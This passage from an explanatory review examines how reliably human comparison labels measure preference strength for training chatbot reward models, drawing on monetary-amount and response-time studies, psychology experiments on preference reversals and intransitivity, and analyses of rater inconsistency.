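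Whitfill and Slocum offer two statistical arguments that these amounts contain information the Bradley–Terry model misses. One is that the model implies a logistic distribution of amounts, whereas the real distribution has a sharper peak and thinner tails. This argument is weak because the model's logistic curve describes how choices between the same two responses vary, not how the size of improvements varies from one pair to another. A dataset could contain mostly small improvements and still fit the model perfectly. Testing the curve would require many judgements of the same pair, but only one rater judged each pair in the training data.

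The other argument is that a model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 55.92% less squared error than a model trained on ordinary labels. This is good evidence that the amounts aren't just noise, since a model can't learn to predict noise. But we would expect training on amounts to help a model predict them, and the result doesn't show that the amounts measure what the improvements are worth.

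### What training on the amounts achieved

The most direct test used pairs of chatbots that differed on only three prompts, so that raters could reasonably say which whole chatbot they preferred. Training on amounts favoured the rater's preferred chatbot in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for ordinary labels, which record only the order of preference. The labels gave the same answer as the amounts in 88% of cases. Strength mattered a good deal in the other 48 cases, where the amounts led to the preferred chatbot 92% of the time and the labels 33% of the time. (These figures add up to more than 100% because some raters liked both chatbots equally.)

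In a larger test with simulated preferences, training a chatbot on preference strengths led to 50% higher average reward than training it on labels. Training on strengths for 2,000 steps also worked better than training on labels for 14,000. However, a reward model supplied the exact strength of every preference, which real people can't do.

The third test used a language model with seven billion parameters, trained on the real amounts. All rows of the table except the last show how often each method favoured the response the rater preferred.

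| Measure | Ordinary labels | Stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by the stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, since training on amounts did better on important differences and worse on style. But random guessing would score about 50% on the unweighted measures, so neither method learned much. The results also depended heavily on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, the unweighted scores were 50% for labels and 65% for amounts, and with a stronger one both fell to 34%. Whitfill and Slocum don't report margins of error for this test. The test gives some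 support to the idea that stated amounts help, but the test with three prompts is better evidence.

### Whether money measures worth

The raters never paid the amounts they stated, so they could have exaggerated. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which hypothetical and real payments were broadly similar. Exaggeration would also be harmless if each rater overstated every amount by the same factor, because the factor would cancel out, but it would matter if raters exaggerated more on some prompts than others, for example by promising large sums for medical accuracy because it sounds responsible.

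Dollar amounts are an imperfect measure of how strong a preference is, even when people pay them. The theory assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a rater however much they have already spent. This is plausible for a few small improvements, but someone who would pay $20 to correct one dangerous answer couldn't pay $20 for each of 1,000. A dollar is also worth more to most students than to most surgeons. To correct for this, Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each rater's amounts by their standard deviation. This reduces the effect of wealth, but it also erases real differences in how much people care, because a rater who thinks most improvements are trivial ends up with the same spread as one who thinks they are vital.

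It is also unclear whose money the rater should imagine spending. A rater without children gains nothing from the safe dose, so if they answer $50, they are probably judging what the dose is worth to a parent. A developer may want to know that, but it doesn't measure how strongly the rater desires anything. Whitfill and Slocum gave several raters the same small set of comparisons and found about 67% congruence between the raters.

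### Close pairs and hidden differences

Near-unanimous choices can conceal how much a difference matters, as in the examples of the dose and the note, and so can an even split. Suppose two responses both give the toddler's dose correctly, but one tells the parent to repeat it every two hours, which is too often. A rater checking the dose may not notice. If half the raters pick each response, a Bradley–Terry model gives the two responses equal scores, although one is dangerous.

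Xing models this with a formula that adds a default and an attention multiplier to the usual difference in scores:

log odds(A over B) = default + attention × (R_A − R_B)

Here R_A and R_B are the scores the responses would deserve if the rater took in everything relevant and applied the intended standard. Attention is zero if the rater learns nothing about the real difference, and grows as the difference becomes easier to detect. The default covers anything else that favours one response, such as its position on the screen or a confident tone. The formula is motivated by rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of information against the effort of getting it. Xing presents the formula as a simplified model, not a strict consequence of the theory.

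With no default, a real difference of 0.2 and attention of 1 give log odds of 0.2, so about 55% of raters pick the better response. A real difference of 4 and attention of 0.05 give the same log odds. Raters find it hard to choose in the first case because the responses are close in quality, and in the second because the difference is large but hard to notice. Either response will do when they are close, but the developer needs to find a hidden difference before training a chatbot on the labels.

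Bradley–Terry scores can mislead a developer even when they fit the comparisons perfectly. Suppose raters judge each response by the quality they notice plus its superficial appeal. The log odds still sum to zero around any cycle of comparisons, as the model requires, but each fitted score combines noticed quality and appeal. A fluent response can therefore outscore a more accurate one, and the developer cannot detect the problem from the comparisons alone.

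### Every majority right, but the ranking wrong

Uneven attention can also put the wrong response on top even when most people choose correctly in every pair. Suppose a chatbot writes three answers about the toddler's medicine. A gives the right dose and explains when to see a doctor. B gives the right dose but leaves out that advice. C matches B almost word for word but gives the wrong dose. Their real scores are 2, 1 and 0. Raters easily spot the difference between B and C because the rest of the text matches. A has a different layout, so it is harder to compare with either. The numbers below follow Xing's example, with no defaults.

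| Pair | Real difference | Attention | Log odds | Raters who pick the better answer | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

If raters compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B scores highest, although A is better and 60% of raters prefer A to B, because the scores follow total wins, as they did with the three colours. Over 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 60 against B and 60 against C, for a total of 120. B wins only 40 against A but 88 against C, for a total of 128. B wins so often against C because its advantage over a bad answer is easy to see.

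The cycle test would detect a problem here, because the log odds around the cycle sum to 2 instead of 0, but it wouldn't show what the real scores were.

### Why more labels don't settle it

Comparison labels can show the log odds as precisely as a developer is willing to pay for, but the log odds are a combination of three unknown quantities. Xing proves that one can choose any real scores and any levels of attention, then find defaults that reproduce the data exactly. The 60% majority for A over B, with log odds of 0.4, has at least these explanations:

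- A is better by 1, attention is 0.4 and there is no default.
- The answers are equally good, and a default of 0.4 favours A.
- B is better by 1, attention is 0.4 and a default of 0.8 favours A.

If raters have no default bias towards either response, the majority's choice shows which one is better, but the log odds give only the product of attention and the real difference. Any positive difference therefore fits the data at some level of attention. A larger reward model or more labels of the same kind can't remove this ambiguity, because all these combinations of attention and difference predict the same labels.

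When raters are less attentive, a developer needs many more labels to tell which of two responses is better, even if the developer knows how attentive the raters are. Xing calculates the minimum number of labels, assuming no default and a known size for the difference between the responses. If attention times the difference is 0.2, the developer needs at least 82 labels to keep the chance of error to 5%. If attention is a quarter as high, the minimum rises to about 1,300.

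A developer could learn more by helping raters notice more without changing the responses, for example by highlighting the instructions on how often to repeat the dose or providing a pharmacist's summary. If a 55% majority then became a 95% majority, raters had probably been missing the difference. If the vote stayed near 55%, the responses would more plausibly be close. Neither result would be conclusive, because highlighting can itself bias raters.

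Some combination of attention and defaults can explain any set of labels, so labels alone can't confirm Xing's model. The model also assumes that the options really differ in a way a more attentive rater would notice. This is reasonable for a dangerous dose, but much less clear for two wedding toasts.

### How long people take to choose

Response times might help show how strong a preference is. According to *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), people who strongly want to skip a product tend to skip it quickly. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) describes the drift-diffusion models that psychologists use to explain this pattern. In these models, noisy evidence for one option or the other builds up until it reaches a threshold. A stronger preference makes the evidence build up faster, so people choose sooner and more consistently. Response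 times are particularly useful when a preference is so strong that people almost always make the same choice, because the choices then reveal little about its strength.

Xing tested this on existing data from 25 people who completed 31,854 trials. In each trial, a person saw two tilted bars and chose the one whose angle was closer to a target. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the real difference between the options. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target, and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, which is far more than the choice did but still little for one trial.

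People also differed in how sensitive their choices were to differences between the bars. The fitted curves imply that when one bar was better by a single step, the least sensitive person would pick it about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. A developer who didn't know who had made which choices could mistake this difference in sensitivity for a difference between the bars. Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was also associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, nearly as much as for one step of real difference. But people may look longer at a bar because they are already leaning towards it.

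The experiment with tilted bars is only indirect evidence about how people compare chatbot responses. The task has a right answer, takes a couple of seconds and gives people no reason to want either bar. Comparing two long answers takes time mainly because people have to read them, so a slow choice may reflect a long text or a slow reader. The experiment also didn't include large differences that were hard to see, which matter most for Xing's argument. A rater who misses the dangerous instruction might choose quickly and confidently, while one who finds it may take several minutes. Anyone can spot a misspelt "grateful" at once, so response times could make the spelling correction look like the stronger preference.

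In the one direct test on chatbot responses, response times were not a useful signal of preference strength. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, ranked each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest, then trained a reward model to put a wider gap between the two responses' scores when the choice was faster. This avoids assuming that a given response time indicates the same strength for every rater. On simulated data, the method needed only 61–83% as many comparisons as ordinary training to reach the same results. The test on chatbot responses used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared responses, with four judgements for each pair. The raters also had to explain their choices and rate several qualities, which may have obscured any link between response time and preference strength.

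Kaufmann and colleagues tried two other signs of strength on the same data. Using raters' own labels of each preference as slight or clear improved accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Using the level of agreement among the four raters improved it by 3 points. The Bradley–Terry model relies on the same kind of evidence, so agreement can't distinguish a strong preference from a weak one that most raters share either. It may have helped mainly by identifying which labels to trust.

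## Psychological experiments on judgement, choice and the making of preferences

Whitfill and Slocum's raters picked the better response and put a price on the improvement. Treating the price as a finer measure of the same preference makes sense only if both answers come from one preference. Psychologists have tested this assumption since the late 1960s, mostly with bets, public policies and household goods, and have found that people's answers often depend on how the question is asked.

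### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed people pairs of bets worth about the same on average. One bet in each pair offered a high chance of a modest prize, and the other a low chance of a big prize. People chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and, in two of the three experiments, named the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

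Lichtenstein and Slovic also kept a transcript of an interview with one student. His safe bet gave him 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points, and his long shot gave him 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600. He chose the safe bet all three times he was asked, but each time he priced it at 400 points and the long shot higher, at 500, 650 and 550. A trader could sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for 400, leaving him with neither bet and 150 fewer points.

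In the largest experiment, 173 students made imaginary choices, and 73% of them priced the long shot higher every time they had picked the safe bet. This kind of reversal made up 42.5% of all answers, and the opposite kind only 3.1%. Random slips don't explain the difference, because the error model that came closest to the data predicted equal numbers of each. Indifference doesn't explain it either, because on a four-point scale the students felt about as strongly about the safe bets they later priced lower (3.10) as about those they priced higher (3.06).

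Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, but not far enough, whereas a choice between two bets has no obvious starting point. In their second experiment, which used buying prices, a larger prize for the long shot raised the price people offered for it but did not affect how often they chose it. The size of the possible losses affected choices but not prices. One participant said that choosing and bidding had given him "two different perspectives on the problem".

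The effect has persisted despite many attempts to remove it. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found it among casino patrons in Las Vegas. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott expected it to disappear with tighter controls and real money. In their 1979 experiment, people who chose the safe bet priced the long shot higher 56% of the time when their pay was fixed, and 70% of the time when it depended on the bets.

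The prices and choices could still both be accurate if people's preferences are circular. Someone might prefer the long shot to £9, £9 to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the long shot. Or preferences might waver, so that a single answer is a poor guide to what a person usually prefers. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) tested both explanations by asking 184 people the same questions repeatedly. The safe bet was an 80% chance of £12 and the long shot a 25% chance of £50. Participants chose eight times between the two bets, and four times between each bet and each of several guaranteed sums. If someone chose a bet over a guaranteed £8 about half the time, their choices implied that the bet was worth £8 to them. Participants also stated the value of each bet directly, four times.

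| | Safe bet | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Average value implied by choices | £8.18 | £6.55 |
| Average value stated directly | £8.87 | £18.32 |

Loomes and Pogrebna measured how much 184 people valued a safe bet and a long shot in two ways. When the values were inferred from people's choices, only 13 people valued one bet more but usually picked the other. When people stated the values themselves, 118 did, and all but one of them valued the long shot more but usually picked the safe bet. Of these, 85 valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safe bet could pay, yet chose the safe bet all eight times.

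Circular preferences and wavering therefore explain little of the effect, at least for these bets. Collins and James (2015) give randomness a larger role, but they too need the change of task to explain the reversals. Answers within each task were also consistent. People who stated a high value for one long shot nearly always did so for another (rank correlation 0.92), but the value they stated for a long shot was only weakly related to the value their choices implied (0.17). Loomes and Pogrebna decline to say which task reveals the true preference.

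Under the proposal to ask raters for amounts of money, a rater's amounts could be consistent, and a model could learn to predict them, even if the rater weighed the qualities of a response differently when naming an amount than when choosing between responses.

### Choosing and matching

In a 1988 paper, Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic reported a similar conflict without any bets. Participants read about two road safety programmes for Israel, where about 600 people a year were dying in traffic accidents. Programme X would cut deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and programme Y would cut them to 570 at a cost of $12 million. When asked to choose, 67% of people picked X. Others saw the same programmes with one number missing, and filled in the number that would make the two equally good. Someone who wrote that X should cost $40 million, for example, implied that Y was better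 when X cost $55 million. Only 4% of the answers implied that X was better at the original figures.

Tversky and his colleagues called this the prominence effect, in which the more important attribute, here saving lives, weighs more in choice than in matching. They suggested that "it saves more lives" is an easy reason to give for a choice, and lets people choose without deciding how much a life is worth, a decision that matching requires.

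In a later test, Persson, in *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, had people adjust medical treatments until they seemed equally good, then choose between them. People chose the treatment with the lower health risk in 92% of choices by the public and 84% by experts, compared with about half if they had picked at random. This result alone doesn't prove that they were inconsistent, because someone who finds two treatments equally good has to break the tie somehow, and health is a sensible way to do it. Tie-breaking doesn't explain the road safety experiment as easily, because most people's matching answers there put Y clearly ahead.

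*Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* (1999) proposes instead that people give the main attribute more weight when their task is to tell options apart than when it is to make them equal. On either account, asking people how strongly they prefer an option wouldn't remove the effect. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* reports that people favoured the option with the better main attribute more often when they chose or judged the strength of their preference than when they matched options or gave money values, with ratings in between.

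Raters used Anthropic's early eight-point scale to report how strongly they preferred one response over another, so their ratings may have had the same bias as simple choices. Raters who regard accuracy as the main attribute could pick the slightly more accurate response even when, by their own trade-offs, the other's clarity outweighs the difference in accuracy.

### Seeing options together or apart

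In 1996, the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered $27 on average for the bigger dictionary and $19 for the smaller. People who saw only one offered less for the bigger dictionary ($20) than for the smaller ($24).

Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad. When people see the dictionaries side by side, they can judge the number of entries, so they give it more weight.

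The dictionary result seems to involve no change in preference, since seeing both dictionaries teaches people something about dictionaries, and they sensibly use it. That explanation is less convincing for Hsee's 1998 experiment with dinnerware. One set had 24 intact pieces. The other had the same 24 pieces plus 16 cups and saucers, nine of them broken, so it had seven more usable pieces. Yet people who saw only the larger set offered $23, while people who saw only the smaller set offered $33. People who saw both offered slightly more for the larger set, but they didn't need to compare the sets to learn that cups are useful. A 2023 replication of Hsee's 1998 studies, led by Andrew Vonasch, mostly succeeded, and the economist John List found the same pattern when he auctioned real baseball cards.

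In these cases people judge better when they see both options, but comparison can also exaggerate small differences. In 2004 Hsee and Jiao Zhang asked students to imagine selling a book of their own poems on campus. Students who considered several possible sales figures expected to be much happier with 240 sales than with 80. When separate groups each considered one figure, those who imagined 80 sales expected to be about as happy as those who imagined 240, while those who imagined selling none expected to be much less happy. Hsee and Zhang called this distinction bias. Comparing the figures draws attention to a difference that the poet, who will have only one sales figure, would hardly feel.

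### One person's circular choices

An individual's choices can form a circle, as the majority preferences of Ana, Ben and Cleo did. In 1969 Tversky used five bets that ran in small steps from a 7 in 24 chance of $5 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4. He showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, without numbers. The chances in neighbouring bets looked almost the same, so people could ignore the difference and choose the bigger prize. Between the first and last bets, the difference in chances was obvious. Tversky expected some people to prefer each bet to the next one, but the last to the first.

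He tested 18 students, kept the eight who seemed most likely to do this, and had them choose between each pair 20 times. Most of the eight had circular preferences, as predicted. Their choices violated what *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) calls weak stochastic transitivity. This condition requires that if A wins at least half the time against B, and B against C, then A wins at least half the time against C. It is the weakest condition that guarantees an overall order.

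Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober reconsidered Tversky's data in 2011, along with data from more than 20 other studies. They pointed out that people can violate this condition without ever having a circular preference. Suppose someone's ranking changes from day to day, and they hold Ana's, Ben's and Cleo's rankings a third of the time each. They will pick A over B, B over C and C over A about 67% of the time each, although no single ranking is circular. Any one ranking can agree with at most two of those three choices, so the three percentages can't add up to more than 200%, and no mixture of rankings could make each of them 75%. Regenwetter and his colleagues tested whether such mixtures could account for the data, and found that they could for much of the evidence for circular preferences.

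The psychologist Michael Birnbaum objected that someone who sometimes has circular preferences can still pass a test based on percentages. He looked instead at whole patterns of answers in his own versions of Tversky's experiment, and still found few people who were consistently circular. The small number of reversals in Loomes and Pogrebna's repeated choices also suggests that consistently circular preferences are rare. For most people, a single ranking that wavers seems a fair description of choices between simple bets, as long as the task stays the same.

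### Answers without opinions

The political scientist Philip Converse doubted that people whose answers changed always had a preference to begin with. He studied interviews in which the same Americans answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question asked whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. People's answers to it two years apart had a correlation of only about 0.3, compared with more than 0.7 for their answers about which party they identified with.

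Converse noticed that answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the longer gap should have produced a weaker match. In 1964 he proposed that the public consisted of a few people with firm opinions and many who answered as if they were tossing a coin. If 30% never change their answer and 70% toss a fair coin each time, the correlation between any two rounds of answers is 0.3, however far apart they are. He called the coin-tossers' answers non-attitudes, and estimated that less than a fifth of the public had real, stable opinions about power and housing.

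Later, when George Bishop and colleagues asked Americans about a Public Affairs Act that didn't exist, about a third gave an opinion. Many may have guessed what such an act would do and answered based on their general trust in government, rather than at random.

The main rival explanation, which Christopher Achen argued for in 1975, is that vague questions can make people with stable opinions give unstable answers. When he corrected for this, the correlations became much higher. In 2008 Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged people's answers to many questions on the same topic, which cancels out some of the error. The averages were nearly as stable as party identification. This is strong evidence that many people have general political leanings. It doesn't show that they have an opinion on each specific question, and a comparison label records an answer to one specific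 question.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply Converse's idea of non-attitudes to raters, but add that comparing two concrete responses can be more direct than answering an abstract policy question. A rater can see that one answer about a carpet stain is clearer than another without having thought about carpets before. Non-attitudes are more likely when raters must judge whether a response about immigration is neutral, or how much a chatbot should encourage a grieving person. Ghafouri and colleagues note that offering survey respondents a "don't know" option dramatically changes the distribution of answers, but a rater who has to pick A or B has no such option.

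### Whether people make preferences or find them

In a 1995 review, Slovic concluded that people often have no ranking of the options before they are asked, and instead construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler had earlier illustrated the idea with three baseball umpires. The first says he calls pitches as they are, and the second says he calls them as he sees them. Slovic's view is close to that of the third, who says pitches are nothing until he calls them.

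People still construct their preferences from desires they already have. Thoma's taste for coffee and her wish to stay calm may be quite stable, even if she only works out how to rank coffee and tea once she is in the kitchen. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a developer can reasonably treat a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts as having a weak preference for A. They distinguish this from having no preference, and from answers that depend on irrelevant features such as the order of the responses.

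Plott replied that people discover their preferences through practice. They answer an unfamiliar task impulsively at first, he argued, then settle on what they really prefer as they see the results. Some evidence supports him. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, had people trade bets in repeated auctions, and reversals became less common. Kim and Hoffman, in *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, found that letting people watch the bets being played before they answered made reversals of the usual kind less common, though these still outnumbered the opposite kind. When Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 people who had reversed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three more after hearing how a trader could exploit them. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected their true feelings.

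These results don't settle whether people discover their preferences or construct them, because people can learn to be consistent without discovering anything. Someone who lowers an inflated price after losing money in an auction has learned how to bid, but may not have learned which bet they prefer. Discovery is still plausible for things people can try. Someone who tries on two pairs of shoes, for example, can discover that one pinches. The marketing researcher Itamar Simonson argues that people can even have dispositions to like products that don't exist yet, which become apparent once the products arrive.

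Raters get little of this kind of experience because they don't try the career advice or give the wedding toast. So even if Plott is right, their answers may come from the early stage when people haven't yet found out what they prefer.

### Wanting without liking

People can also want something out of proportion to how much they enjoy it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge studies this in rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. He treats these reactions as a measure of liking, and how hard a rat works for food as a measure of wanting.

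In 1989 Berridge, Terry Robinson and a colleague reported an experiment in which they removed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger that many scientists then associated with pleasure, from rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. But when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths, the rats licked their lips as much as normal rats did. A 2003 experiment led by Susana Peciña tested mice bred to have unusually high dopamine. They ran to a sweet reward faster than normal mice and were distracted less often, but showed no more signs of liking it. In 2020 Shelley Warlow and colleagues used laser light to stimulate part of the amygdala whenever rats came near a rod that gave electric shocks, and some of the rats kept going back to touch the rod.

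Berridge and Robinson use the distinction to explain addiction. They think that repeated drug use makes the wanting system oversensitive to drugs and to reminders of them, so addicts can crave a drug more without enjoying it more, or even while enjoying it less. Some human evidence comes from a 2010 study of about 3,000 patients with Parkinson's disease. Of those taking drugs that mimic dopamine, 17% had a problem such as compulsive gambling or shopping, compared with 7% of the others. But the study didn't measure how much the patients enjoyed gambling, and those who took the drugs may have differed from the others in other ways.

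The animal experiments are good evidence that motivation and pleasure depend on partly separate brain systems, but weak evidence about how often the two diverge in healthy people. Depleting a rat's dopamine is a drastic intervention, and most people who want a biscuit enjoy it when they get one. Berridge's "wanting" is also narrower than ordinary desire. It is a pull triggered by a cue, such as the smell of bread, and someone can want to finish a tax return without feeling any such pull. It differs from akrasia, which requires a judgement about what is best.

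For chatbots, the distinction is mainly a reason to ask about motivation and enjoyment separately. Someone who keeps returning to a flattering chatbot is motivated to use it, but may not enjoy the conversations much.

### Two responses on one screen

A rater usually sees two responses together, whereas a user normally sees one. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet. Response A has nine steps and opens with a slightly condescending remark about people who drink near carpets. Response B has five steps and is polite. Next to A, B looks incomplete, and a rater may forgive the remark for the sake of the extra steps. A user who sees only B probably won't notice that four steps are missing, and a user who sees only A may be annoyed by the remark. The number of steps corresponds to the number of entries in Hsee's dictionaries, and the remark to the torn cover.

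If this is right, features that are easy to compare, such as length, formatting and the number of examples, matter more in the labels than they do when people use the responses. This is an inference from experiments on dictionaries, dinnerware and imaginary poems, not chatbot responses. But Lichtenstein and Slovic observe that when people compare two options, they can compare them directly, attribute by attribute, and this does not seem specific to bets.

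Comparison may also make raters better judges than users. If A calls for cold water and B calls for hot, the rater has a reason to check which is right, while a user who sees only one response doesn't know there is a disagreement. So side-by-side rating could give too much weight to the number of steps and still be the better way to catch advice that would ruin a carpet.

A developer could test the inference by showing some people both responses and others only one, then asking the second group how satisfied they were after trying the advice. If the inference is right, A's lead should shrink or disappear in the second group. Votes on Arena couldn't be used for this test, because visitors there also compare two responses.

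## Studies of the people who rate AI responses

Experiments with bets and dinnerware can only suggest how people compare chatbot responses. Some researchers have studied raters directly, often by checking whether a rater gives the same answer when shown the same item twice.

### Scoring the same thing twice

Ghafouri and colleagues ran this check on two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' responses out of 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100 for harm. Few datasets include two ratings of the same item by the same person, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for near-repeats. They used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then paired prompts that had similar numbers and the same rater. They called a pair inconsistent if the rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points.

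By this standard, people were inconsistent on 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). One person in PRISM typed "Hello", got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and scored that reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, someone gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

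The percentages are less convincing than these cases. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had identical responses. In the others, the responses differed at least slightly, so the rater may have had a good reason to score them differently. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues report a much higher rate, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, at the same threshold for similar prompts. Many of those pairs probably also have the same prompt but different responses.

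The PluriHarms figure of 35.7% comes from just seven pairs of requests, and by Ghafouri and colleagues' own analysis, the two requests in four of those pairs should get different scores. In one of the four, the first request asks how a school records grades, and the second asks what personal details it keeps about its pupils. People scored the second 23 points higher on average, as Ghafouri and colleagues expected, yet anyone who scored it at least 15 points higher is counted as inconsistent in the 35.7%. On the three pairs with much the same meaning, 71% of people's scores were within 15 points of each other. The 17% that were more than 30 points apart are better evidence of inconsistency than the 35.7%.

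### Why people changed their scores

Ghafouri and colleagues closely examined 44 cases in PRISM where a person gave clearly different scores to the same response from the same chatbot. They sorted the cases partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content.

| Explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion (a non-attitude) | 25 | The greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
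| A preference constructed while answering | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| A measurement error | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| A real but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

The reply about Kanye West could seem balanced one day and evasive the next, so this explanation is plausible, but the scores can't confirm it. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk fell into the first category, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign that their categories are meaningful. But they had used generic content as a reason for putting a case there, which partly explains the pattern. The person who scored the greeting may have had no opinion of it, or may have been comparing it with other responses they saw that day.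 Because the 44 cases include only inconsistent scores, they can't show how common non-attitudes are among raters.

### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters' inconsistency doesn't average out, because the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scored requests 13 points more harmful on average. They report that for 18.6% of requests, removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on whether the request is harmful.

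However, this analysis measures consistency by comparing the spread of a person's scores for all the requests on one theme, such as privacy, with the spread of that person's scores for randomly chosen requests. It doesn't use repeated answers. Suppose two people's scores vary equally overall. One scores five privacy requests at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because the requests differ in harm, and the other scores all five at about 95. The first person looks less consistent, though they may have read the requests more carefully. Strict raters may therefore look consistent partly because they score nearly everything on a sensitive theme as very harmful.

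The number of reversed verdicts is also hard to interpret. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated votes by five raters at a time. Compared with votes by all raters, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. It is unclear how these counts relate to the 18.6%. Removing half the raters at random would presumably reverse some close verdicts too.

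Most raters' scores varied less within a theme than across random requests, so most weren't answering at random. Screening applicants for age, education, politics or personality wouldn't solve the problem, because these traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent.

### Noise, carelessness and cost

Statisticians already have models for unreliable answers that give each rater and each item its own level of noise, and defenders of current practice can point to these. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that different failures need different remedies. A company should discard an answer from someone with no opinion, but it should improve a question if the answers depend on its wording. A single noise level doesn't distinguish these two problems. This is a good reason to collect answers to repeated and reworded items, though a richer statistical model could then use them.

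A simpler explanation for the inconsistency is that raters were careless. Ghafouri and colleagues argue against this because the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and it varies with wording and content. But someone can pass a check and still barely read the third greeting they are shown, and raters' judgements do look careless in the cases where a chatbot repeated the prompt.

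Cost is a weaker objection to repeating items. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of them would add $250 to a $5,000 rating job. They acknowledge that nobody has shown whether removing inconsistent raters, or giving them less weight, produces better reward models.

Raters whose scores vary may still make consistent comparisons. Someone who scores two responses 80 and 60 on Monday, then 60 and 40 on Friday, has lowered both scores by 20 points but still prefers the first response. A consistent rater can also be wrong. Someone who always picks the longer response will make the same choice every time a comparison is repeated, as will someone who takes "helpful" to mean informative when the company meant emotionally supportive.

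### Repeating a comparison

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether people repeat their choices in actual comparisons. Participants compared two chatbot responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of them (68%). The figure was 74% when they had first called the response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Participants could also answer that the responses were about the same, so some who didn't repeat their choice may have become undecided rather than preferring the other response.

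Leaving such ties aside, at least two explanations fit the 68%. People might pick their favourite 80% of the time, in which case two answers would match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Or they might have firm preferences in 36% of comparisons and choose at random in the other 64%, where half of their answers would match by chance. Every label is evidence of a preference under the first explanation, but nearly two thirds are random under the second. A third round of answers wouldn't distinguish the explanations. Over four rounds, people would give the same answer every time in 41% of comparisons under the first explanation and 44% under the second, so a developer would need many comparisons to tell which was right.

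Raters can be more consistent when describing responses than when stating preferences. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw 24 pairs again in the reverse order, they gave the same score for similarity of meaning 19 times and for overall similarity 16 times, and no score changed by more than one point. The samples are small and the scales differ, so this is only weak evidence that preferences are harder to report consistently.

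### Agreement between raters

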